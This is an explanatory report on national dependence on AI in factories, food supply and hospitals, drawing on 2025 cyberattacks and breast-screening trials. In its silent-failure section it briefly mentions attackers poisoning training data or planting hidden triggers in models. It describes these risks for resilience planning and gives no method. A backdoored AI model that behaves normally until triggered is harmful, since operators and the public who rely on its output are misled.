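# State dependence on AI in manufacturing, food, health and security

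## What does it mean for a state to depend on AI?

A state depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when its essential services would fall below an acceptable level if they lost the AI they use and could not quickly replace it. These services include manufacturing, the food supply, hospitals and the armed forces. Few recorded failures so far are failures of AI itself, so much of the evidence comes from breakdowns of ordinary automation, software and computer networks, and it applies only partly to AI.

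Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm a country's health, safety, security or economy. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a similar definition based on European Union practice and lists the eleven sectors in the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food. That list does not include manufacturing in general or the armed forces. The US government listed sixteen sectors in 2013, including critical manufacturing and the defence industrial base.

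Private companies own and run much of the infrastructure a state relies on, so the state can become dependent on AI through thousands of purchases that no minister approved. It is also worse placed than any single company. A hospital that loses its AI can borrow staff from a nearby hospital, but if every hospital loses the same AI on the same day, none has staff to lend.

### Using AI and depending on it

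Suppose two hospitals use the same AI to read X-rays. One still employs radiologists who read X-rays themselves every week, so it can return to its old method within an hour. The other let most of its radiologists go and would need months to hire replacements. Only the second hospital depends on the AI, although an inspector might see no difference between the two on an ordinary day.

The two hospitals differ in fallback capacity: the people, skills, equipment and stocks that can keep a service running without the AI. Fallback capacity largely determines substitution time, which is how long it takes to restore acceptable service by other means after losing the AI. What counts as acceptable is partly a political decision. A government might tolerate two weeks of late tax refunds but not an hour without ambulance dispatch.

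The same distinction applies in industry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, production lines and power plants. The guidance describes a fictional operator that wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, so that it can cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the AI stopped, the generator would keep running, but the operator would lose its warnings. Breakdowns would probably become more common over the following months unless crews went back to inspecting the generator on a fixed schedule. The operator depends on the AI if it no longer has the crews to do those inspections.

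An organisation can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the security analyst Anna Corsaro describes how operators get used to following a tool's advice until the tool in effect makes the decisions, and how organisations rarely document the change. Corsaro presents this as a general pattern and gives no measured cases, but it is plausible. If it is right, an organisation's own records can understate how much it relies on AI. The nine agencies list a similar risk, that staff will lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

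### Three ways to lose an AI system

In an outage, the AI stops working, perhaps because of a power cut, a software fault, a broken network connection or an attack. Outages are disruptive but easy to notice, so staff can switch to the fallback at once. The supplier usually wants the service restored as much as the customer does.

In a withdrawal, someone takes away a system that still works. A supplier might discontinue the product or refuse to serve a particular customer, a foreign government might forbid its export, or a domestic regulator might order operators to switch it off. In a passage about data, CISA and its partners remind operators that companies based abroad are subject to foreign governments and may have to follow directions that go against the operator's interests. Engineers have nothing to repair after a withdrawal, so the loss can last until the user finds a substitute. But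 a withdrawal may come with notice, and if the notice period is longer than the substitution time, the user may lose no service.

In a silent failure, the AI keeps running but its output is wrong. One cause is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since its training data was collected. A factory can cause drift by changing its production process. Corsaro uses "silent drift" to describe a system that keeps producing plausible output without setting off the usual alarms. Sabotage can look much the same to operators. Sharma and Pursiainen describe attackers who tamper with a model's training data or plant a hidden trigger in it, so that the model appears normal until the trigger activates.

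When an AI system fails silently, nobody knows to call on the fallback, even if trained staff and spare equipment are in place. Operators who have stopped checking for themselves will miss any problem the AI misses.

### How to measure the loss

Sharma and Pursiainen recount how research on infrastructure has moved from preventing every failure towards resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential service going and recover. Disaster researchers often illustrate this with a resilience curve, which plots the level of service over time. The curve is flat in normal times, drops at the shock and climbs back as the service recovers. The total loss is the area between the normal level and the curve. If normal service is 100 units a day and Q(t) is the service delivered at time t, this area is the integral of 100 − Q(t) from the shock until full recovery.

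Suppose a service delivers 100 units a day, drops to 40 when its AI fails, and recovers in a straight line over 10 days. The loss is the area of a triangle 60 units deep and 10 days long, which is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 units, or three days of normal output. The table compares this case with some variations. Its last column assumes that 60 units a day is the lowest acceptable level.

| Case | Lowest level (units a day) | Days to full recovery | Units lost | Days below 60 |
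|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 40 | 10 | 300 | 3.3 |
| Recovery in half the time | 40 | 5 | 150 | 1.7 |
| Higher floor | 70 | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Both improvements | 70 | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| Ten-day delay before recovery begins | 40 | 20 | 900 | 13.3 |

Halving the recovery time and raising the floor from 40 to 70 each cut the loss to 150 units, but the last column shows that their effects differ. The service still spends more than a day and a half below the acceptable level with quicker recovery, but never falls below it with the higher floor, so by the definition above it no longer depends on the AI. A planner who looked only at the total loss would rate faster substitution and more fallback capacity on the first day equally, which could be a mistake.

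Faster recovery matters most where the floor is hard to raise. In the delayed case, the service stays at its floor for ten days while managers look for staff or negotiate with a new supplier. It loses 600 units during that wait, twice the total loss from the original failure.

For goods that keep, such as grain or spare parts, a reserve of 300 units would cover the entire loss in the original case, but surgical operations cannot be stored.

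The curve can also describe a silent failure, although recorded output may not show the drop. Suppose an AI that inspects products starts to let faults through, and a plant delivers 90 good units a day instead of 100 while its own count stays at 100. If nobody notices for 60 days, the plant loses 600 good units before recovery begins.

These figures are illustrative. The method also gives every lost unit the same weight, even though a clinic can catch up on 300 postponed routine check-ups but a dialysis unit cannot make up 300 missed sessions.

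### AI, older automation and the cloud

Many services need computers to operate but would carry on without AI. For example, a water company may have a controller that uses a fixed rule to start its pumps when the tank falls to a certain level. The company then adds an AI that forecasts demand and schedules pumping for the hours when electricity is cheap. The AI runs in a supplier's data centre, which the company reaches over the internet.

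If the AI fails, the controllers keep filling the tank, but the electricity bill rises. If the cloud fails, the company loses the AI and anything else it keeps there, perhaps maintenance records and remote displays, but the pumps still run. If the controllers fail, somebody has to drive out and work the pumps by hand. The company uses AI and relies on the cloud for convenience, but it depends on automation that may be decades old.

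Ordinary automation is often the fallback for AI. The nine agencies advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Some tasks can't be done manually. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. A grid operator that replaced its older control software with AI and then scrapped it would have no fallback for that task, however many engineers it employed.

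In practice the layers are hard to tell apart, first because the term "AI" can also cover older software. The agencies' guidance concentrates on machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. But the agencies also define a category of AI without machine learning, which includes ladder logic, the rule-based programming that has long run industrial controllers. By that definition, the water company's old pump controller is also AI. The conclusions of a survey or an accident report will depend on whether it counts such systems.

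Manufacturers also sell the layers as one product. According to the agencies, some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and the AI may need an internet connection to function. The agencies advise buyers to ask where the supplier hosts its models, whether the product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and whether the operator can turn the AI features off. A buyer who never asked may learn the answers only during a failure. If the whole device stops working, it can take time to work out whether the model, the connection or the controller was at fault.

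### Why adoption figures do not measure dependence

In the US, 25.0% of business establishments use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Goldman Sachs cited in December 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In the EU, 20.0% of companies used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to its open data portal (data.europa.eu, *Artificial intelligence in Europe*). Among infrastructure operators, the share was 34% for electricity and other utility companies but generally below 12% in sectors such as transport and storage.

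Other measures give much higher numbers. More than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, by the measure in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI.

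The wording of survey questions explains some of the spread. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) plots the results before and after the change. About 12% of companies with 250 or more employees answered yes in September 2025. Under the new question, about 30% did by February 2026 and about 40% by October. The later rise looks like real growth, but nobody can say how much of the earlier jump was growth and how much came from the new wording.

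Even a perfectly worded survey question about whether firms use AI would reveal little about whether they depend on it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Most of those firms could presumably stop using it immediately with little trouble. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a Census Bureau survey, similarly found that 57% of US firms that had adopted AI by January 2026 used it in three or fewer business functions.

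Dependence also varies with how AI is used. CISA and its partners note that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically serve the business side of an infrastructure company, while predictive models are used closer to the machinery. The EU's 34% includes both an electricity company whose press office drafts letters with a chatbot and one whose control room follows an AI's recommendations all day.

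Adoption figures can also make dependence look smaller than it is. They count firms, so a utility that supplies a whole region may count no more than a corner shop. Weighting firms by employment raised the share using AI from 18% to 32% in the working paper. The US survey also leaves out farms and, because it covers only businesses, the armed forces. A country with a low average adoption rate can still depend heavily on AI in a few places where failure would be serious.

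The surveys' basic questions cover whether a business uses AI now and whether it expects to in six months. To estimate dependence, a government would need to know how much each essential service would decline without its AI and how long it would take to recover. An operator can measure both by switching the AI off under controlled conditions.

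## What would stop if factories and the food supply lost their AI?

Most factories that lost only their AI would probably keep running for a while, with more waste and more breakdowns. Production would stop quickly where AI controls a machine directly, or where it decides where goods go and nobody can do so another way. The food supply has the same weak points but less time to respond, because food spoils and animals need care every day.

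The closest real tests of such a loss are five cyberattacks in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the Japanese brewer Asahi, the US grocery wholesaler United Natural Foods (UNFI), and the British retailers Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S). All five companies lost ordinary computer systems, and none of the cases was a failure of AI.

### What AI does in a factory

In predictive maintenance, a model checks readings such as vibration and temperature for signs of wear. The machines keep running without the model, as in the earlier generator example.

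Automated visual inspection uses cameras and an image model to pick out faulty goods. A production line can run without it, but a maker of brake parts can't ship unchecked parts, so the line slows to the speed of human inspectors. If the line makes 60 parts a minute and one person can check 10, the plant needs six inspectors on every shift to keep its normal pace.

Scheduling software assigns each machine its next job. Without the software, a plant can usually follow its last schedule for a few hours or days, until a late delivery or a rush order makes it useless. After that, planners can draw up a new schedule on a spreadsheet, though it will probably leave machines idle more often.

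Losing robot control can stop a production line at once. Many industrial robots don't need AI because they repeat movements that an engineer programmed. But a robot that uses a vision model to pick jumbled parts out of a bin can't work without the model. People can take over only if there is room for them to stand and the parts are light enough to lift.

Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that manufacturers and other industrial operators are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a physical process and adjusts it. Lee warns that a fall in the AI market could make a product unavailable overnight, and urges operators to find out now whether they could go back to manual or older systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, and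 gives no count of early adopters. Direct control by AI may still be rare in factories, but it is the use most likely to stop production if the AI is lost.

### From the field to the shop

On arable farms, satellite guidance steers tractors along set lines. This is mostly ordinary automation, and a driver can take the wheel if it fails. Some newer sprayers use image models to recognise weeds and spray only those. Without the model, the farmer can spray the whole field, which costs more in herbicide but saves the crop. A driver can't take over a driverless machine built without a cab, and a week's delay at harvest can ruin a crop if it rains.

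On livestock farms, sensors on collars or ear tags detect changes in movement or feeding that may mean illness. People can watch the animals instead, if enough of them still work there. Some milking robots use AI to find the teats, while others use older automation. Milking robots are harder to replace than the sensors, because a farm that installed them may have removed its old milking parlour. If such a farm had 180 cows and one worker with a portable machine could milk 10 an hour, milking every cow twice a day would take 36 hours of work. The farm would need several extra workers and at least two machines.

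Food processors use cameras to sort produce and robots to cut and pack it. They have the same problems as other factories, but their raw material also spoils during delays.

Supermarkets use forecasting models to estimate how much of each product each shop will sell, and ordering systems to turn the estimates into deliveries. A chain with 500 shops and 10,000 products needs five million estimates, far too many for people to keep up to date. Without the models, the chain could repeat last week's order or use a fixed rule that reorders a product when stock runs low. Shelves would stay fairly full, but shops would have too little ice cream on the first hot weekend and too much the week after. M&S reports using AI selectively for decisions such as pricing and waste reduction (*Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026*, 2026). Losing AI of that kind would reduce profits before it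 caused shortages.

Because national surveys count firms, they can't show how many production lines or herds rely on these uses.

### Factories that stopped for want of information

JLR responded to an intrusion in late August 2025 by first shutting down all its systems worldwide (JLR, 2025). Production stopped on 1 September for five weeks (BBC, *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*). The company's British plants normally make about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so five weeks of lost weekdays comes to roughly 25,000 cars.

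JLR's machines could probably have kept working. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that classifies cyberattacks by their economic damage, traced the halt to the shutdown of JLR's internal IT. It warned that the cost would be higher if the attack had also seriously damaged operational technology. JLR certainly lost the information that connected its plants to other businesses. Supply Chain Digital's *How JLR’s Hack Reshaped Thinking on Supply Chain Resilience* describes suppliers who could not dispatch parts or receive schedules without access to JLR's database, and dealers who could not register new cars.

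JLR's staff found manual workarounds for payments and help desks, but not for coordinating the production of a car, according to Redfern (2025). Some manufacturers can do more by hand, as the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro did after a cyberattack in 2019. JLR restarted its plants in phases from 8 October and reached normal production by mid-November, about eleven weeks after the halt.

In October 2025, before the recovery was complete, the Cyber Monitoring Centre used a model to estimate that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. JLR recorded £196 million in cyber-related costs for the quarter to September, but that figure excludes lost sales and its suppliers' losses. Revenue in the next quarter was still 39% lower than a year earlier, which JLR (2026) attributed partly to the time it took to distribute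 cars around the world after production resumed. The company was also winding down old Jaguar models and facing US tariffs and a weaker Chinese market, so the attack explains only part of the fall.

Asahi's case shows even more clearly that a factory can stop when nothing in it has failed. Ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, hit the company on 29 September 2025. According to Drinks Intel, the attack did not directly affect the production systems, but many breweries stopped because Asahi could not process or ship orders. A brewery that can't ship its beer soon runs out of room to store it.

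Asahi began processing orders by hand on 1 October. Within about two weeks of the attack, all six of its Japanese breweries were running again, but they were making only its main beer, Asahi Super Dry. This made the manual work easier because clerks had far fewer products to track. Staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax, according to The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025), and shipments were still severely reduced more than a month after the attack. In late November, Asahi was aiming to return its logistics to normal by February 2026, though without its full range of products, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025). *Asahi domestic beer sales remain under pressure* (Best, 2026) reports that the company's beer sales in Japan were still down 11% from a year earlier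 in January.

Asahi lost much more than Japan did, because drinkers could buy another brand and rival brewers gained from the attack. To measure how much it depends on a system, a government has to subtract what competitors can supply, which can't be found in company accounts.

### Food that moved on paper

The three food distributors kept some goods moving throughout. UNFI shut down its whole network in early June 2025, according to CyberScoop (2025), and paused deliveries to Whole Foods supermarkets. A photographer found bare frozen food shelves at a Californian branch on 11 June. UNFI restored online ordering on 16 June and said it had broadly returned to normal capacity by 26 June, but several customers said service did not recover until July, according to Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025).

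After a cyberattack, UNFI's staff moved what they could without their systems. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that the company estimated $350 million to $400 million in lost sales, and a further $20 million in extra labour, spoilage and inefficient manual work. The lost sales far exceeded the cost of the manual work because people could not do enough of it.

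The Co-op fared better, partly because it had divided its network into separate zones. Its digital chief, Rob Elsey, and its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, described the attack to the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). On 25 April, an intruder impersonated an employee and got the password reset. The Co-op's defences detected suspicious activity on the account within minutes. Six days later, staff found software in one zone of the network trying to contact the attackers, so they blocked all communication within that zone and rebuilt about 40 key machines. Restoring service took about two weeks.

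During those two weeks the Co-op used its continuity plans to order food for its shops, and its depots went back to manual processes. All its shops stayed open. The paper systems already existed, but Kendal-Ward told MPs that the important thing was how often a company tests them. Managers gave priority to "lifeline stores" in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers have no other shop nearby. The company diverted food and drink to these remote communities, according to Retail Systems' *Co-op admits losing £206m after cyber-attack*. Even so, people in rural areas where the Co-op is the only large supermarket felt the shortages most, according to the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales*.

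The Co-op's legal services business could do less by hand, because its staff logged on through systems that the company had locked. It stopped taking new clients and worked on the most urgent cases. Co-op (2026) estimates that the attack cost the group £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit over 2025, and attributes a lasting change in shopping habits to the disruption.

M&S took much longer to recover. Attackers entered its systems on 17 April by impersonating someone. The company noticed two days later and shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee on 8 July that all the stores had traded throughout, but the automated warehouse at Castle Donington was still not back in operation. M&S had reopened its online shop by then, after losing roughly £10 million in profit for each week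 it was closed. Norman expected work on some background systems to last until October or November.

Staff in the food halls could keep selling but could not match deliveries to demand as well as the software had. M&S lost food to waste because people allocated stock by hand, according to interactive investor's *M&S predicts return to profit growth*. The company first expected the attack to reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance. Its annual results record £131.3 million in direct costs and £100 million received from insurers. Food sales for the year still rose 7.0%, while sales of fashion, home and beauty, which rely more on the website, fell 7.7%.

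The company's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Norman said retailers can't afford to buy spare systems as banks do, since a bank may pay for perhaps three times the cloud capacity it needs. So a state that wants shops to have that level of protection would probably have to pay for some of it or require it by law.

### How long each sector can wait

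If a shop holds S days of normal sales in stock, and manual ordering brings in a fraction m of its normal deliveries, its shelves are empty after S ÷ (1 − m) days. If worried customers buy a fraction p more than usual, the time falls to S ÷ (1 + p − m) days. The table applies these formulas to a shop with two days of stock.

| Deliveries, as a share of normal | Days until empty at normal demand | Days until empty if demand rises 20% |
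|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 |
| 86% | 14 | 5.9 |

This shop would need about 86% of its normal deliveries to get through two weeks of disruption like the Co-op's. Even then, a modest rise in demand would empty it in six days. The sub-committee's chair, Liam Byrne, put a similar scenario to Norman, in which several retailers are disrupted at once while a social media campaign spreads fear of shortages. Norman did not know of any forum where the British government and companies rehearse such a crisis.

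The shop could hold a month of tinned food, but it can't usefully stock more fresh fish or salad than it can sell before they spoil. Wholesalers and factories that handle fresh food have the same limit. Japanese convenience stores depend on frequent deliveries. Although beer keeps for months, retailers in Japan were warning of shortages of Asahi products within four days of the attack, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Faces Beer Crunch After Cyberattack Hobbles Asahi’s Output* (2025).

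Livestock farms would have the least time to replace a lost AI system. A dairy cow that misses several milkings is in pain and at risk of infection. In hot weather, chickens in a closed shed can die within an hour or so if the fans stop. An ordinary controller without AI usually runs the fans, and farmers protect the birds with alarms and a generator. If a farmer lets AI control the ventilation, the older controller needs to stay connected and ready to take over, because nobody could install one in time.

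Car plants keep little stock in order to save money. Under just-in-time manufacturing, suppliers deliver parts only when the plant needs them, which relies on constant communication, as Motor Finance Online explains. A carmaker needs every part to finish a car, whereas a grocer can still sell whatever products arrive. Suppose a car needs 1,000 different parts and manual ordering gets each one to the line on time with a probability of 99.9%. If the delays are independent, the chance that every part is there is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. This helps explain why JLR's output fell to zero while the grocers' fell only partway. Carmakers ran into the same problem in autumn 2025, when a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies of simple chips.

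A country can go longer without new cars than without milk, but small suppliers to carmakers may not survive that long. Motor Finance Online describes Genex UK, a 17-person metal pressing firm near Walsall that temporarily laid off most of its staff without pay when JLR's orders stopped. JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay suppliers early, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Without that money, some suppliers might have closed before JLR was ready to buy from them again, and JLR would then have lacked their parts even with its computer systems restored.

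### What carries over to AI

In all five cases, the problem was in the systems that determine what people make and where they send it. A government looking for dangerous dependence on AI should therefore check ordering and scheduling systems as carefully as robots. Losing these systems can stop a plant just as completely, and an inspector who walks the factory floor won't see them.

The cases also suggest that manual work can keep a simplified service going for weeks. Asahi brewed one kind of beer, and the Co-op prioritised its island shops. Manual work should also help if AI is lost, provided staff know which products and customers come first.

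But these figures are a poor guide to what an AI failure would cost. The attacked companies lost many systems at once and switched off much of what still worked to contain the intruder. They then had to make each system safe before reconnecting it. A supermarket that lost only its forecasting model would still have its stock records, email and suppliers' order forms. It could go back to a simple reordering rule the same day, so the losses from an isolated outage would probably be far smaller.

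Losing AI could be worse in other ways. JLR and M&S rebuilt the systems they had lost, but a company whose supplier withdraws an AI model may have nothing to rebuild. Most of the attacks also hit a single company while its competitors kept working. If several supermarkets bought forecasts from the same supplier, one failure could leave them all short of stock, and customers would have nowhere else to go. M&S also had people who had done the work before. Norman could remember the clipboards the company used before electronic timekeeping, but a manager hired ten years from now may have no such memories.

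All five companies also knew within days that something was wrong. Their cases don't show how quickly a food company would notice a silent failure, such as a forecasting model that slowly began to underestimate demand. Shops might spend weeks blaming suppliers or the weather for the resulting shortages.

### Does AI make farming more fragile?

Critics of AI in farming worry more about thousands of farms following the same advice than about a single farm losing its software. Suppose 100 farms each have a 10% chance of choosing the wrong planting date. If they decide independently, about ten will get it wrong in a typical year, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 follow one model that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is still ten farms a year, but there is a one in ten chance that every farm fails in the same year. A country can make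 up for the loss of ten farms with food from the other 90, but would need reserves or imports if all 100 failed.

A shared model could also do slow damage. If its developers train it to maximise this year's yield, it may recommend too much fertiliser or too little care for the soil, and each farmer would see good harvests for years before the harm appeared. Sharing a model would help attackers too, because tampering with one supplier's data could affect many farms.

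The opposing case is that farms were never independent of one another. They face the same droughts, buy the same seed and read the same advice, so many harvests already fail together. Warnings of disease or dry weather from a model could make those shared failures rarer. Better forecasts also reduce food waste and shortages in shops. M&S wasted more food when staff allocated stock by hand, which supports this indirectly, but that is evidence for automated allocation in general and doesn't show how much AI adds to older software.

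Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose the shared model is wrong 5% of the time, and farmers deciding alone are wrong 10% of the time. The model halves the average loss, so each farmer does better by using it. But it also creates a 5% chance each year that every farm fails at once, which was very unlikely before. A farmer who can insure against a bad year has good reason to use the model. A government responsible for feeding the country might accept a slightly lower average harvest to avoid that risk, or keep the model and pay for larger grain reserves. Fresh milk can't be stockpiled, so dairy farms would still need another way to milk their cows.

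## What would hospitals lose if AI were withdrawn?

Most hospitals that lost their AI tomorrow could keep treating patients, because doctors and nurses still make most of the decisions. Hospitals would mainly lose staff time. AI now does part of the reading, sorting and paperwork that staff used to do, and a hospital can take that work back only if it still employs enough people. Remaining staff may also have lost some skill, as studies of colonoscopy suggest, but a service can fail for lack of staff even if their skills are intact.

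### Which tasks AI does

Most clinical AI gives advice. In breast screening, it scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) for cancer risk and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. Triage software moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. On the wards, models use patients' records to estimate who is getting worse, and a nurse decides whether to fetch a doctor. Without these tools, staff would read scans in order of arrival and check patients at fixed times.

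Administrative tools save a smaller amount of time with each use. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor corrects and signs. Scheduling software predicts which patients will miss their appointments so that clerks can offer the slots to others. If a scribe saves a doctor two minutes on each of 20 patients, the doctor gains 40 minutes a day. A clinic that has used that time for two more appointments would have to cancel them if it lost the scribe.

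In a few tasks, AI acts without a specialist's approval. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of an AI that examines the eyes of people with diabetes for retinal damage. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked its readings at the clinic. A clinic that uses such a system may never have employed an eye specialist, so without the AI it would have to send its patients elsewhere.

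AI prescribing is still at the pilot stage. Since October 2026, Utah has let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. If Utah ended the pilot in its first weeks, the reviewing physicians could probably take over the patients. Later, there could be thousands of patients and very little physician time set aside for them. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state. A lapsed prescription for blood pressure tablets is more serious than a delay in treating acne.

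Hospitals could lose some AI tools with little effect. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%. Doctors may benefit more from newer models, but withdrawing an accurate tool does not always cause a large loss.

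### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on how much work AI takes over comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which is called double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and showed them its findings.

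Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reading workload fell by 44.2%.

Finding more cancers at screening is less useful if more dangerous ones are missed. The trial therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so they could call AI "non-inferior". This means AI is unlikely to raise the rate of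 interval cancers by as much as a fifth, but the trial can't show that it lowers the rate.

Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The researchers did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

### If the readers had gone

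Suppose a screening service needs 100 hours of reading a week. With AI it needs 55.8 hours, and it cuts its staff to match. If the AI is then withdrawn, each remaining radiologist would have to read 1.79 times as much (100 ÷ 55.8), which would turn a 40-hour week into a 72-hour week. This illustration assumes that every reading takes the same time and that the service lets go every reader it can spare.

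Nobody could work those hours for long, so the service would have to lower its standards. It could keep double reading, but with 55.8% of the hours it needs, it would invite each woman every 43 months instead of every 24. Or it could have one radiologist read each mammogram, which would take 50 hours a week and leave 5.8 hours for second opinions. Every woman would then be screened on time, but without either the second reader or the AI. Hiring would not solve the problem quickly, because radiologists in Britain need about five years of specialist training after medical school and two years as junior doctors.

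The size of the problem depends on how much reading work AI saves. The operator determines that saving by choosing which risk scores need only one human reader, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, chose more cautiously than the Swedish researchers. There, AI is the first reader for women at low risk and a radiologist is the second, while two radiologists read all other mammograms. Reading work fell by 33.5% (Vejborg, 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). The table applies the staffing calculation to this and other published savings.

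| Where the saving comes from | Cut in reading work | Work per remaining reader after withdrawal | Months between screens if nobody works more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Region of Denmark, in use | 33.5% | 1.50 times | 36 |
| Western Australia, validation study | 41.4% | 1.71 times | 41 |
| MASAI trial | 44.2% | 1.79 times | 43 |
| Danish simulation | 62.6% | 2.67 times | 64 |

Raising the cut from 33.5% to 62.6% almost doubles the time saved, but more than triples the extra work each remaining reader would face after a withdrawal, from 50% to 167%. A service can limit the extra work by keeping some of the readers it no longer needs. If the one in the example gave up only half of its spare hours, it would have 77.9 hours left, and each reader would have to do 1.28 times as much after a withdrawal. Overtime might cover the extra work for a few weeks.

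### Have hospitals cut staff?

Most screening services that use AI adopted it because they had too few radiologists, and there is little sign so far that these services have dismissed any. In June 2023, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan, after radiologists had worked evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* mentions no cut in posts and reports that the queues and the out-of-hours work have ended and that radiologists now spend more time on women with a diagnosis.

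Denmark's case is similar. Before the Capital Region introduced AI, it had several unfilled specialist posts in breast radiology, and the regional authority, Region Hovedstaden, warned that the service relied on so few people that absences quickly lengthened waiting times. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme, said the goal was to reduce the workload without compromising quality. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that software in New South Wales is replacing one of the two initial readers for women having their first mammogram, though a radiologist still reads every image.

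These services are less exposed than the one in the example because their radiologists still work there. If the AI failed, managers could move them back to screening, but they would have less time for other work. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination, in which a radiologist examines a woman and may take a biopsy, takes as long as 30 to 50 single readings. If the AI had saved as many readings as it did in MASAI, going back to double reading would add about 880 readings for every 1,000 women screened. Radiologists would then have no time for roughly 18 to 30 diagnostic examinations, so women who may already have cancer would wait longer.

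A service can also become dependent on AI by growing, without dismissing anyone. Nicholls cites a British census that found a 29% shortage of radiology consultants and 8% growth in demand for imaging. Suppose a service needs 100 hours of reading a week and its staff can do only 71. AI cuts the need to 55.8 hours, which leaves the staff with time to spare. If demand then grows by 8% a year and the service hires nobody, the spare time runs out after about three years. By then, double reading would take 127 hours a week, again 1.79 times what the staff can do. Staffing records would not reveal this dependence, because the number of posts would not have changed.

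New Zealand may be heading this way. Its national breast screening programme raised the upper age limit from 69 to 74 in October 2025, which added to its shortage of radiologists. McBeth (2026) reports in *BreastScreen Aotearoa seeks AI solutions to address workforce pressures* that four months later the health service was asking suppliers for AI that could help. If AI makes it possible to screen the wider age range, losing the AI could mean telling women over 69 that they no longer qualify.

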